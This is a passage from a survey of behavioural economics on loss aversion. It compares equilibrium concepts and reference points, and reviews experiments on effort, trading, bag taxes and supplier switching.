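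In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin suggested that the right concept depends on when a person commits to a choice. Personal equilibrium fits a choice that she has anticipated but makes shortly before the outcome, such as whether to buy insurance on a rental car. Choice-acclimating equilibrium fits a choice that she commits to long before the outcome, as with most other insurance. If the choice comes as a surprise, neither concept fits, because her reference point is what she expected before she knew she would have to choose.

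These differences can be large. In one of Kőszegi and Rabin's numerical examples, which includes curvature, a person with $1 million faces an even chance of winning or losing $100. She would pay about $9 to avoid the risk if it took her by surprise, $48 if she had anticipated the choice, and $71 if she could commit early. They therefore warn that laboratory experiments, where subjects often have little idea what they will be asked to do, may understate people's aversion to small risks they expect.

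Dato and colleagues describe the timing differently, applying the choice-acclimating concept to decisions that a person faces rather unexpectedly. This makes sense if the outcome comes late enough for her expectations to adjust to her choice, but if it follows at once, her earlier expectations should still matter.

The theory doesn't specify how quickly expectations adjust or when a person starts thinking about a choice. If a shopper has been thinking about a pair of shoes for weeks, her reference point should reflect all the prices she thought possible. If she first considers them when she sees them in the shop, only the price on display matters. A modeller has to judge which case applies.

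These questions matter less in Gul and Shalev's approach, which uses a single reference point equal to the gamble's value. The player prefers the sure amount whenever it exceeds 4/3, whether or not her reference point adjusts when she considers switching. Shalev proved a similar result for any game in which each player makes exactly one decision and learns nothing before making it.

### Converting between notations

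The λ in Kőszegi and Rabin's formula isn't the ratio that an experimenter would observe. Suppose a subject expects to keep what she has. Winning a dollar gives her 1 in material utility and η in gain-loss utility. Losing a dollar costs her 1 and ηλ. An experimenter who ignores material utility and fits the kinked function from the first kind of model will therefore estimate a loss-aversion coefficient of

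(1 + ηλ) ÷ (1 + η).

When λ is above 1, this is lower than λ because gains and losses count equally in material utility. It gets closer to λ as η increases.

The net loss weight, δ = η(λ − 1), measures how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. In a choice-acclimating equilibrium, η and λ affect choices only through δ, so these choices can't reveal η and λ separately. For instance, the even chance of 0 or 4 is worth 2 − δ.

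| η | λ | Net loss weight δ | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.75 |

The two measures can rank people's loss aversion differently. The last person in the table has a higher δ than the person above her but a lower observed ratio. Setting "λ = 2" may therefore imply quite different behaviour in different models.

For a fairer comparison, we can choose λ so that the observed ratio is 2 in every model. With η = 1, this raises Kőszegi and Rabin's λ to 3. The next table gives the certainty equivalent of the even chance of 0 or 4 in both cases.

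| Model | λ = 2 | Observed ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference point of 0 or 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Fixed reference point of 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gamble's own value | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Preferred personal equilibrium | 1.6 | 1.33 |
| Choice-acclimating equilibrium | 1 | 0 |

When the observed ratios match, preferred personal equilibrium gives the same answer as Gul's theory. Choice-acclimating equilibrium gives an implausible answer, since she regards an even chance of winning 4 as no better than nothing and a smaller chance as worse than nothing. A chance q of winning g is worth qg × [1 − (1 − q)δ] to her, so when δ is 2, a free 1% chance of winning $100 is worth about −$0.98, and she would pay to get rid of it.

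Kőszegi and Rabin defend this as an extreme form of a real tendency. In their example, a small chance of release makes a prisoner worse off because it makes staying in prison harder to bear. They also cite experiments by Gneezy, List and Wu in which people valued a risky prospect below its worst possible outcome. But they accept that people may not foresee that hoping for a prize will make losing it more painful, and that such people would take the free chance.

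*A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence* (Masatlioglu and Raymond, 2016) proved that a loss-averse person in a choice-acclimating equilibrium will value some gambles below their worst outcome whenever δ is above 1. An observed ratio of 2 puts δ above 1 for any η. Even at 1.7, the safer average from Brown and colleagues' data, δ stays below 1 only if η is less than about 0.43. A modeller who uses this equilibrium concept therefore has to assume fairly weak loss aversion or accept that players will value some gambles below their worst outcome.

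### Bracketing

So far every outcome has been an amount of a single good, but most economic decisions involve at least two, such as money and whatever it buys. The modeller must then decide whether a person compares each good with her reference point separately (narrow bracketing) or adds them up first and compares the net sum (broad bracketing).

Kőszegi and Rabin use narrow bracketing in their example of a consumer buying shoes. Suppose the shoes are worth $100 to her, with η = 1 and λ = 2. If she doesn't expect to buy them, getting them is a gain, which counts twice (once in material utility and once as a gain), and paying is a loss, which counts three times. She buys only if three times the price is at most 200, which means a price of about $67 or less. If she expects to buy them, going without counts as a loss of 300 and keeping her money counts as a gain of twice the price, so she buys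 at any price up to $150.

At prices between $67 and $150, buying and not buying are both personal equilibria, so what she does depends on what she expected to do. In the preferred equilibrium, she buys whenever the price is below $100, as she would without loss aversion. With broad bracketing, she would consider only the net benefit of $100 minus the price, and would buy below $100 whatever she had expected. The bracketing assumption also determines whether a player who pays a fee to compete for a prize feels the fee as a separate loss or as a smaller prize.

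It isn't always obvious what should count as a separate good. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine someone who expected to drink six ounces of one brand of orange juice and is offered eight ounces of another brand that tastes almost the same to her. If each brand counts separately, she loses six ounces of one and gains eight of the other, and with the parameters above she refuses. If both count as juice, she gains two ounces. They argue that the categories should follow what people experience as psychologically distinct, which is sensible but still requires judgement.

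Some modellers apply loss aversion to only some of the goods. In *Never Say Never* (Balzer and Rosato, 2023), bidders at an auction are loss-averse over the item but not over the money they pay for it. This makes it easier to see how becoming attached to an item affects bids. Balzer and Rosato justify this by arguing that people don't usually feel money spent on purchases as a loss, and that their income may already be quite uncertain.

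Bracketing also applies to separate risks. In Kőszegi and Rabin's example of the person with $1 million, an unavoidable risk of up to $100 either way reduces what she would pay to avoid the $100 gamble from $48 to about $9. An unavoidable risk of up to $1,000 reduces it to 56 cents. Nearly everyone faces risks of that size, so in the model, loss aversion can noticeably affect people's attitude to small gambles only if they consider each gamble largely on its own. Psychologists have found that people often do this, but Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that relatively little is known about when and how much.

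### What the axioms add

Formulas like these contain terms that nobody can observe directly, such as expectations and feelings of loss. Researchers use axioms to work out which patterns of choice each formula implies, and therefore what evidence could distinguish between the formulas.

Masatlioglu and Raymond did this for choice-acclimating equilibrium with straight-line gains and losses. They fixed η at 1, so their λ is δ + 1. When λ is between 1 and 2, they showed, a loss-averse person makes exactly the same choices as someone with no loss aversion who is pessimistic about probabilities. The pessimist replaces the probability z of doing at least as well as some outcome with

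w(z) = (2 − λ)z + (λ − 1)z².

If λ is 2, this equals z², so she treats the even chance of winning 4 as a one-quarter chance, and the gamble is worth 1, as before. Choices among gambles can't show whether she fears disappointment or underweights her chance of winning.

This result allowed Masatlioglu and Raymond to draw on decades of experiments about how people weight probabilities, and much of that evidence counts against choice-acclimating equilibrium. The formula shrinks every chance of the best outcome, and it shrinks small chances by the largest proportion. With λ = 2, a 1% chance becomes a 0.01% chance. Yet experiments usually find that people exaggerate small chances, as prospect theory assumes. Choice-acclimating equilibrium is therefore a poor model of why people buy lottery tickets, though it may still be a good model of how they feel about fairly even risks.

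Gul's theory and choice-acclimating equilibrium have similar motivations, but they never describe the same person unless she is not loss-averse. They differ when a coin flip decides which of two equally liked options she gets. In Gul's theory, an even chance of 0 or 4 is worth the same as a sure 4/3, and a coin flip between the gamble and the sure 4/3 is also worth 4/3. In a choice-acclimating equilibrium, the gamble is worth the same as a sure 1, but a coin flip between the gamble and the sure 1 is worth only 0.75. The value falls because the flip adds uncertainty about what she will get, and so more chances for disappointment. This is also why some loss-averse players refuse to randomize.

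Many experiments can't distinguish Gul's theory from a choice-acclimating equilibrium because they use only gambles with two outcomes. If a subject values an even chance of 0 or 4 at 4/3, she could be following Gul's theory with a λ of 2 or a choice-acclimating equilibrium with a δ of 2/3. Offering her a coin flip between the gamble and a sure 4/3 would help to show which one she follows.

Masatlioglu and Raymond also found that a form of Rabin's argument about small bets applies to the straight-line version. Suppose someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, no matter what other gamble she already holds. Under common assumptions about material utility, she must also refuse a gamble with a 99.46% chance of winning nearly $100,000 and a loss of $20,000 otherwise. They conclude that modellers need curved gains and losses to explain choices over both small and large stakes.

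Another solution is narrow bracketing, in which a person considers each bet on its own. In this model, someone who already faces large risks hardly minds a small one, so without narrow bracketing she would refuse the small bet in every case only if her material utility were sharply curved. With narrow bracketing and a δ of 1, she refuses the small bet and accepts the large one even without curvature.

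Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, tries to derive both the reference point and λ from six axioms instead of assuming them. The reference point maximizes a function of gains minus penalized losses. λ is the slope of the loss function divided by the slope of the gain function, and it varies with the size of the outcomes. Charles-Cadogan presents the formula as unique only within a restricted class of models, and some of the restrictions largely determine the result. One axiom, for example, requires λ to grow without limit as outcomes become more extreme.

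The symbol λ is also easy to misread, because this theory multiplies losses by 1/λ, so a higher λ reduces their weight. At the reference point, the loss function is λ times as steep as the gain function, but multiplying it by 1/λ seems to make the slopes equal, so a tiny loss counts no more than a tiny gain. The penalty on losses shrinks as the outcomes move further apart, which is hard to reconcile with Mrkva and colleagues' evidence that loss aversion is weaker at small stakes.

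## How does a loss-averse agent respond to a cost?

A cost makes any player worse off, but a loss-averse player gives it extra weight only if it leaves her below her reference point. The same fee can therefore deter one player without changing the decision of another who is equally loss-averse but has a different reference point.

### Which costs count as losses?

Suppose a woman drives to a concert and has to pay $20 to park. If she measures losses from the money she had when she left home, the charge is a loss even if she expected it. If she measures them from what she expected, it is a loss only if it surprises her. In Gul's theory, she measures them from the value of the gamble she chose, which already includes any certain charge, so such a charge isn't a loss.

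A forgone gain is money a player could have had but didn't get, such as a $20 discount for arriving early. Standard economics treats missing the discount like paying a $20 charge, since either leaves her with $20 less than she could have had. If she measures losses from the money she already had, missing the discount isn't a loss. But if she was sure of getting the discount, missing it hurts as much as an unexpected $20 charge.

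| | Counting from the money she had | Counting from the value of her gamble (Gul) | Counting from what she expected (Kőszegi and Rabin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charge she was certain of | Loss | No loss | No loss |
| A charge she thought possible | Loss | Loss | Partly a loss |
| A charge she never imagined | Loss | Outside the theory | Loss |
| A missed discount she thought possible | No loss | Loss | Partly a loss |
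| A missed discount she never expected | No loss | No loss | No loss |

A loss-averse player compares the outcome with everything she thought might happen. If she thought there was a one-in-four chance of a charge and then has to pay it, she feels three-quarters of it as a loss.

A sunk cost is one that a player has already paid and can't recover. Under standard theory, she should ignore it, and a loss-averse player will do so once her reference point has moved to include it. Until then, she may take risks to get back to where she was. With λ = 2 and no curvature, she would normally refuse an even chance of winning or losing 10. If she has just lost 10 and her reference point hasn't moved, the same bet would leave her at either 0 or −20, which she feels as 0 or −40, an average of −20. Refusing would leave her at −10, which she also feels as −20, so she will accept the bet if the odds are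 even slightly in her favour.

### How much will she pay?

Suppose a loss-averse agent with η = 1 and λ = 3 can get a benefit worth 10 to her at a cost c. She compares the benefit and the cost with her reference point separately, and an experimenter would observe her weighing losses twice as heavily as gains.

Suppose she expected to pay. If she goes ahead, she gets 10 − c and feels no gain or loss. If she backs out, she loses the benefit, which counts as 30, and gains the c she saves. She therefore pays if 10 − c is at least c − 30, which is true for any cost up to 20.

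Now suppose she expected not to pay. The benefit is then a gain and counts twice, as 20. The payment is a loss and counts four times, once in material utility and three times as a loss. Paying is worth 20 − 4c, so she refuses any cost above 5.

If the cost is between 5 and 20, the agent does whatever she expected to do. At a cost of 12, a woman who expected to pay will do so even though the benefit is worth only 10, because paying is worth −2 to her and backing out is worth −18. A woman with the same preferences who didn't expect to pay would refuse even at a cost of 6.

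The two limits are the benefit of 10 multiplied and divided by the observed ratio of 2. With a ratio of 1.7, they would be 17 and about 5.9. For gain-seekers, the order reverses. With a ratio of 0.8, a gain-seeker who expected to pay will pay only up to 8, while one who didn't will pay up to 12.5. At a cost of 10, a gain-seeker would abandon whichever plan she had made, so neither plan is a personal equilibrium.

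As in Kőszegi and Rabin's shoe example, the limit is the value of the benefit, here 10, if she nets the cost against the benefit or can choose her plan in advance. It is also 10 in a choice-acclimating equilibrium, because her expectations adjust to whichever option she picks, so the outcome doesn't surprise her.

A surprise increase falls between these cases. If she expected to pay p and the cost turns out to be higher, she will pay up to 10 + p/2. If she expected to get the benefit for free, she will pay no more than 10. If she expected to pay 8, she will accept a final bill of 14, even though she would never have planned to pay that much. A seller could exploit this by advertising a price of 8 and adding a fee of 6 at the end.

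### When a change in cost has no effect

The second example concerns how much to do instead of whether to do it. A worker earns 1 per unit of effort e and has an earnings target of 10. She counts only gains and losses from the target, with λ = 2, and her effort costs her ce²/2. Her payoff is

e − 10 − ce²/2 if e ≥ 10, and 2(e − 10) − ce²/2 if e < 10.

At effort e, one more unit of effort costs her about ce, which is 10c at the target. That unit is worth 2 below the target, where it reduces a loss, but only 1 above it. If 10c is between 1 and 2, she gains by raising her effort to the target but not by going past it. She therefore chooses an effort of exactly 10 for every c from 0.1 to 0.2.

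| Cost of effort, c | Effort with λ = 2 | Effort with no loss aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 2.5 |

When the cost c doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, a worker with no loss aversion halves her effort, but the loss-averse worker doesn't change hers. The loss-averse worker's effort is 1/c when c is below 0.1 and 2/c when c is above 0.2, so doubling c within either region halves her effort, just as it does for the other worker.

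The size of the flat range depends on the observed ratio of losses to gains. If she also cared about her earnings for their own sake, with η = 1 and λ still 2, the ratio would be 1.5 and effort would stay at 10 for c between 0.2 and 0.3.

Unlike a loss-averse worker, a gain-seeking worker with λ = 0.5 never stops at exactly 10, because extra earnings are worth less to her below the target than above it. Her effort falls gradually as c rises to 0.075, then drops at once from 13.3 to 6.7. If a workforce includes both types, a small rise in costs could leave some workers' effort unchanged and greatly reduce that of others.

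These results are for a cost that doesn't count towards the target, such as tiredness. A fee that comes out of her earnings works differently. Suppose c is 0.15 and she must pay a fee of 2 however much she works. A standard worker would ignore the fee, since she can't avoid it. But if the loss-averse worker still wants to take home 10, she raises her effort from 10 units to 12. With any fee above 3.3, she works 13.3 units and falls short of her target.

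A levy of 10% on earnings also makes her work harder, since she now needs 11.1 units of effort to take home 10. At 30%, the reward for effort is too low to justify reaching the target, and her effort falls to 9.3. If she lowers her target by the levy or fee, her effort stays at 10 under both the 10% levy and the fee of 2. To predict even the direction of her response, we therefore need to know whether the cost counts towards the target and whether she lowers the target in response.

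### Do people feel spending as a loss?

In the first example, unplanned spending was a loss. In *The Boundaries of Loss Aversion*, Novemsky and Kahneman (2005) proposed that people don't feel a loss when they give something up "as intended", and that this generally includes money spent on purchases.

*When Do Losses Loom Larger Than Gains?* (Ariely, Huber and Wertenbroch, 2005) describes the main comparison behind this claim. Buyers said what they would pay for an item, while other participants said how much money they would find as attractive as the item if they could choose between the two. The second group would give up nothing either way. If paying felt like a loss, the buyers should have named lower amounts, but the two groups valued the items about equally. Sellers still wanted about twice as much as buyers would pay.

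This is hard to reconcile with a model in which all unexpected spending is a loss, because participants had probably not arrived expecting to buy anything. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people resist spending money they haven't set aside for a particular use, but may feel a loss if they fail to spend money they have set aside. This resembles the first example, in which backing out of a planned purchase is painful.

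If she weighs gains and losses of money equally but is still loss-averse about the benefit, the lower limit in that example rises from 5 to 10, while the upper limit stays at 20. She is no longer reluctant to make an unplanned purchase, but she is still reluctant to abandon a planned one. Balzer and Rosato leave money out of gain-loss utility, which would make the limits 20 and 40. Someone who hadn't expected to buy would then pay 20 for a benefit worth 10. That seems implausible for ordinary purchases, even if the assumption makes auctions easier to analyse.

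Novemsky and Kahneman also studied purchases in which buyers might not get the item, which they compared to putting money into a poker pot. These buyers did seem averse to the possibility of losing their money. Novemsky and Kahneman considered this result less reliable than the others, but it is more relevant to many games. A person who pays to enter a contest may get nothing in return, so her entry fee may feel like a loss even if the price of a mug doesn't.

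Ariely and colleagues had doubts about the method, in which participants named the most they would pay and then bought the item if a randomly drawn price was no higher. In theory, a standard buyer's answer shouldn't depend on which prices are likely. But in another experiment, the average offer for a mug was $3.33 when a price of 10 cents was especially likely and $8.47 when a price of $25 was. An effect this large makes it harder to trust the method to detect loss aversion, though it doesn't obviously explain why buyers and choosers gave similar values.

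Trading experience may also matter. In 2003 the economist John List reported that the most experienced dealers in a sports-card market didn't show the usual reluctance to trade away an item they had just received. Dealers acquire goods to sell them, so this fits the idea that giving something up as intended isn't a loss. But less experienced people might be reluctant because they are unsure whether the trade is fair, and people who dislike parting with things may be less likely to become dealers. Both possibilities make the result weaker evidence that experience removes loss aversion itself.

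### A five-cent tax and a five-cent bonus

Homonoff (2018), in *Can Small Incentives Have Large Effects?*, compared a five-cent tax on disposable bags with a five-cent bonus for using reusable ones. From January 2012, shops in Montgomery County, Maryland, had to charge the tax on each disposable bag. Some grocery stores in the area already gave customers the bonus for each reusable bag they used instead. Under either policy, switching from a disposable bag to a reusable one made a customer five cents better off.

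Observers stood at store exits in Montgomery County, in Washington, DC, and in Arlington, Virginia, and recorded the bags of more than 16,000 customers. Before the tax, 82% of customers in Montgomery County used at least one disposable bag. The tax reduced this share by 42 percentage points, after allowing for changes in the neighbouring areas. The share using reusable bags depended heavily on whether there was a tax and very little on whether there was a bonus.

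| Store policy | Customers using a reusable bag |
|---|---|
| Neither | 13.1% |
| Bonus only | 15.4% |
| Tax only | 44.2% |
| Both | 47.8% |

If customers treated free disposable bags as their reference point, the tax was a loss and the bonus was a gain. Loss aversion would then explain why the tax had more effect. But the comparison is imperfect because the stores had chosen whether to offer the bonus, so their customers might have differed. Even if every customer who used a reusable bag at the bonus stores did so because of the bonus, it would have had less than half the effect of the tax.

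Awareness explains part of the difference, since 98% of customers knew about the tax but only 52% of those at bonus stores knew about the bonus. After adjusting for this, Homonoff estimated that the tax raised reusable bag use by 33.4 percentage points and the bonus raised it by 5.6.

To estimate λ, Homonoff assumed that the inconvenience of bringing a bag follows a bell curve across customers. The figures for stores with no incentive and stores with only a bonus determine the curve. Given that curve, a bonus would have to be about 25 cents to have the same effect as the tax, which implies a λ of 5.3 (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 14.8). Without the adjustment for awareness, the same calculation gives a λ of more than 9.

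Both figures depend on the small difference between 13.1% and 15.4%, so they are poor measures of λ. A value above 5 would also be surprising with so little money involved, given the evidence that loss aversion is weaker at small stakes. Homonoff accepts that something else may have contributed. People may particularly dislike paying for things that used to be free, and a law may change their view of what is acceptable. Surveys before and after the tax found no clear change in attitudes to disposable bags, but they were too imprecise to rule one out.

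The effect also lasted. On the first day of Washington's own bag tax in 2010, 58% of customers at one chain used a disposable bag. By the last week of that month the share was below 42%, and it stayed near that level for the rest of the two and a half years of data. Homonoff argues that this fits a fixed reference point better than one based on expectations. If the reference point depended on expectations, people who had come to expect the tax should have stopped feeling it as a loss and gone back to disposable bags.

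But customers who switched would have come to expect to bring a bag and pay nothing. Suppose a shopper has η = 1 and λ = 3, and compares money and inconvenience separately. When the tax first surprises her, she will bring a bag if she values the inconvenience at less than five cents. Once she expects to bring one, paying the tax would be an unplanned loss, so she would keep bringing it even if the inconvenience rose to ten cents. The lasting effect is therefore consistent with either kind of reference point.

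### Why people don't switch supplier

Many people stay with an expensive supplier even when comparing and switching would take little effort. *Consumer loss aversion and scale-dependent psychological switching costs* (Karle, Schumacher and Vølund, 2023) shows that loss aversion could keep people from looking for a better deal, even if looking costs nothing.

Suppose a customer knows that a comparison site will offer her either a basic contract or a premium one, with equal probability. The premium contract is worth $100 more to her and costs $100 more. Either would leave her $30 better off than her current contract. If she plans to take whichever contract comes up, she faces gains and losses in both quality and price. With η = 1 and λ = 2, she feels a gain of $100 in quality a quarter of the time and a loss that counts as $200 a quarter of the time, which averages −$25. The effect for price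 is the same, so the plan gives her −$50 in gain-loss utility. This outweighs the $30 benefit of switching, so she prefers not to look at the site.

If she netted quality against price, she would see a certain gain of $30 and switch. Ordinary risk aversion wouldn't stop her, because her net gain is the same whichever contract comes up. Letting her expectations adjust to her choice doesn't solve the problem as it did in the first example, because she still has to commit to looking before she knows what she will find.

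The psychological cost grows with the size of the purchase. If the two contracts differed by $200 instead of $100, the psychological cost would be $100 instead of $50. In the working-paper version, Karle and colleagues (2021) collected estimates from other studies that show a similar pattern. Search costs were around $2 per item for books costing about $20, while switching costs were around $240 for mobile contracts worth about $390. The time needed to switch is unlikely to explain such a large figure. But the two estimates measure somewhat different things, and the second is a much larger share of the price, so the size of the purchase can't be the only reason they differ.

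If this explanation is right, making comparison sites easier to use won't persuade everyone to switch. Karle and colleagues suggest telling customers about a contract that is identical to their current one but cheaper, because it involves no trade-off between price and quality. Paying people to switch could also work, and those with the most to gain would need the smallest payments. In the example, a customer who would save $30 needs another $20 to make the plan worthwhile, while one who would save $45 needs only $5.

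Karle and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in August 2021. Participants chose whether to accept three gambles, each with an even chance of winning 50 cents or losing 10, 30 or 50 cents. The researchers classified anyone who refused at least one gamble as loss-averse, which was 54% of the 937 people who answered consistently. After controlling for age, gender and education, loss-averse people were less likely to have switched providers in the previous three years, by about 9 percentage points for mobile, 13 for internet and 9 for electricity. These differences became smaller after controlling for general willingness to take risks, and the difference for mobile providers was then only weakly significant.

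The measure of loss aversion was crude. Someone with no loss aversion would be indifferent to an even chance of winning or losing 50 cents, but would count as loss-averse if she refused it. The survey also didn't test whether uncertainty about price and quality put people off switching. A customer who judges gains and losses against her current contract would also be reluctant to give up its good features for a cheaper contract, even if she knew exactly what the alternative was.

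## What do people measure gains and losses from?

Loss aversion predicts nothing until someone specifies the reference point, and most situations offer several. Suppose a worker gets a $500 bonus. She might compare it with any of these amounts:

| Reference point | Amount | How the $500 feels |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo (her salary without a bonus) | $0 | Gain of $500 |
| Target (the cost of a holiday) | $600 | Loss of $100 |
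| Past payoff (last year's bonus) | $450 | Gain of $50 |
| Another person's payoff (a colleague's bonus) | $700 | Loss of $200 |
| Expectation (what her manager promised) | $500 | Neither |

With λ = 2 and no curvature, the value of the same bonus ranges from +500 to −400.

Economists usually model comparisons with other people separately, as a dislike of inequality. In one standard model, which Gächter, Huang and Sefton (2017) use in *Disappointment Aversion and Social Comparisons in a Real-Effort Competition*, a person's utility is her own payoff, minus α for each dollar she is behind the other person or β for each dollar she is ahead. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, an extra dollar is worth 1.50 to her when she is behind and 0.75 when she is ahead. Her utility therefore has a kink at the other person's payoff, and the slopes on either side have the same 2-to-1 ratio as with a λ of 2. Unlike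 an ordinary gain, however, being ahead bothers her.

The possible reference points often coincide. Someone who owns a mug and has no plans to sell it had the mug yesterday, has it now and expects to have it tomorrow. If she asks a high price for it, we can't tell which of these she is measuring the loss from. To find out, an experimenter has to change one reference point and keep the others the same.

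### Why the choice can't be left open

The worker with an earnings target earns 1 per unit of effort and has a λ of 2. Suppose her cost of effort, c, is 0.1. Without loss aversion she would do 10 units of work, but she does 15. An analyst can explain this by saying her target is 15.

Her pay then rises by 10%. If she cuts her effort to 13.6 units, the analyst can say that her target stayed at 15. If she still does 15 units, her target must have risen to 16.5, in line with her pay. If she does 16 units, it must have risen to 17.6. For any level of effort between 11 and 22 units, the analyst can find a target that fits, so her response can't count against the theory, whether she works less, more or the same.

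In *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011) warn that if researchers choose a reference point for each case, a model may fit because of that freedom and not because its assumptions are right. Studies of people who seem to work towards a daily income, such as taxi drivers, have typically treated the target as unobserved. Crawford and Meng tried to avoid this by using drivers' average wage on each day of the week as a proxy for their expected earnings.

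Kőszegi and Rabin proposed that the reference point is whatever the person correctly expects. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the odds and therefore knows what subjects ought to expect. Researchers can then derive the theory's prediction before seeing the data, although they still have to choose between personal and choice-acclimating equilibrium. The two standard tests of the theory use effort and trade.

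### Working for an uncertain payment

Abeler and colleagues paid students at the University of Bonn 20 cents for each table of 150 zeros and ones in which they correctly counted the zeros. The students could work for up to an hour and stop whenever they liked. Before starting, each student chose one of two sealed envelopes, which she opened only after she had stopped working. One held a card saying that she would get her earnings, and the other a card saying that she would get a fixed payment instead. The fixed payment was €3 for 60 students and €7 for another 60.

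Under the standard theory, the size of the fixed payment shouldn't matter, because a student who gets it earns nothing extra for her work, whether the payment is €3 or €7. The size also shouldn't matter if she measures gains and losses from the money she arrived with, because that is the same in both groups.

The size of the fixed payment does matter if a student compares what she gets with what she might have got. Suppose δ, the net loss weight, is 1. While her earnings are below the fixed payment, another table is worth 15 cents to her because it reduces the loss she will feel if she gets her earnings. Once her earnings are above the fixed payment, another table is worth only 5 cents because it increases the loss she will feel if she gets the fixed payment. Without loss aversion, each table would be worth 10 cents. A loss-averse student should therefore tend to stop near the fixed payment.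 She should stop exactly there if, at that point, she would need between 5 and 15 cents to be willing to count another table.

| | Fixed payment of €3 | Fixed payment of €7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings on stopping | €7.37 | €9.22 |
| Average working time | 31.7 minutes | 38.1 minutes |
| Stopped at exactly €3 | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| Stopped at exactly €7 | 3.3% | 16.7% |

Average earnings differed by €1.85, with a standard error of €0.92, so the difference was only just statistically significant. The clustering is more convincing, because the most common stopping point in each group was that group's own fixed payment.

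Abeler and colleagues tested whether the students stopped at €3 simply because they kept seeing the number. They gave another 60 students envelopes containing cards that offered either €5 plus their earnings or €8. These students never saw the number 3, but stopping at €3 still guaranteed them €8 from either envelope, and 13.3% stopped there. A further 60 students got their earnings for certain, with an even chance of €3 on top. They saw the number as often as the original group, but stopping at €3 no longer protected them from a loss, and only 3.3% did so.

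Salience therefore can't explain the clustering, but the pessimism about probabilities in Masatlioglu and Raymond's result might. A student who acts as if the worse envelope has a three-quarters chance of being chosen would also value another table at 15 cents when earnings are below the fixed payment and at 5 cents when they are above it. Abeler and colleagues found that students who turned down more small gambles stopped with earnings closer to the fixed payment, but a pessimist would turn down those gambles too. The experiment is good evidence that people care about what else might have happened, but weaker evidence that they care because expectations are their reference point.

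### Trading when trade is uncertain

Trading experiments can test what people use as a reference point without depending on how they weigh one sum of money against another. Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, gave subjects an item and varied the chance that they would be allowed to trade it. If a subject's reference point is simply the item she has, this chance shouldn't affect whether she wants to trade.

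If a player's reference point is what she expects to take home, her chance of being allowed to trade should affect her choice. Suppose she has a mug and can ask to swap it for a pen, with η = 1 and λ = 3. If she has only a 10% chance of being allowed to swap, she expects to keep the mug even if she plans to ask for the pen, and she will follow through only if she values the mug at no more than 58% of the pen's value. With a 90% chance, she expects the pen and will follow through even if she values the mug up to 73% more than the pen.

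People can also carry out a plan to keep the mug, whatever the chance of trading, as long as the mug is worth at least half as much to them as the pen. Many people will therefore have two plans they could carry out. If they choose the better one, expectations have a much smaller effect. When the chance of trading is 10%, they will keep the mug if it is worth at least half as much as the pen. When the chance is 90%, they will keep it if it is worth at least two-thirds as much. Only people who value the mug at between half and two-thirds as much as the pen will choose differently in the two cases, so a small experiment could easily miss the effect.

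Ericson and Fuster found, as predicted, that subjects were more likely to keep their item when they had a lower chance of being able to trade it. In another experiment, they varied people's chances of getting an item and measured how much those people valued it. They concluded that expectations at least partly determine reference points.

### Conflicting results

Other researchers soon got different answers. In *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?*, Heffetz and List (2014) tried to separate the effect of people's expectations from the effect of simply being assigned an item. According to *Heffetz and List 2014 on reference* (2015), an online outline of the study, they ran three experiments in which a coin flip determined whether each subject got a mug or a pen. In one condition, they then told subjects there was a 99% chance they would have to keep the item. Heffetz and List checked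 that subjects believed the odds, and found that assignment could affect choices but that expectations didn't play a large role.

In *Randomizing Endowments* (2019), Cerulli-Harms, Goette and Sprenger varied the chance that subjects would be forced to trade. If a forced trade is likely, a loss-averse person can't expect to keep her item, so she should be more willing to give it up. Experiments with 930 subjects gave tentative support for this, but small changes in the design affected the results.

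The evidence on effort is also mixed. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, repeated 18 experiments, including those of Abeler and colleagues and of Ericson and Fuster. They used enough subjects to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. For a result like Abeler and colleagues', that requires more than 300 people instead of 120. They found a significant effect in the original direction in 11 of the 18 experiments, and the average effect was 66% of its original size. Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, describes Abeler and colleagues' result as only weakly replicated.

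Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017) reported a more direct conflict with the theory in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*. A loss-averse person's effort should move steadily in one direction as expectations rise, but in their experiment it changed direction. Having too few subjects might explain a weak average effect, but it is a less natural explanation for a reversal.

One possible reason for the conflict is that subjects understood the odds but hadn't got used to them. Kőszegi and Rabin themselves give the example of someone who has long expected to receive $100 and learns five minutes beforehand that she won't get it. She believes the news at once but still feels a loss five minutes later. Laboratory subjects often have only about five minutes to form a new reference point. Heffetz credits the idea for the study to a 2010 email in which Kahneman doubted that psychologists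 would accept a complicated set of instructions as a good way to change expectations.

Heffetz had subjects repeatedly watch and take part in demonstrations of the relevant odds to help expectations sink in. In two trading experiments with 480 subjects, these demonstrations moved behaviour towards the theory's predictions. In two effort experiments, with 127 and 120 subjects, they made no significant difference. Heffetz suggests that the table-counting task may be a poor test of the theory. That may be right, but an explanation that works for only one of the two tasks can't account for all the conflicting results.

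März (2016), in *Framing, Expectations and Reference Points*, found that describing the same decision differently could also change people's reference points, by changing when they first focused on the decision. If so, knowing the odds isn't enough to know the reference point, and researchers regain some of the freedom to choose it that using expectations was supposed to remove.

### When opposite reactions cancel

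All these tests assumed that everyone is loss-averse. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) points out that gain-seekers should react to a change in expectations in the opposite way from loss-averse people. An average effect of zero could therefore mean that expectations don't matter, or that they affect everyone but in opposite directions.

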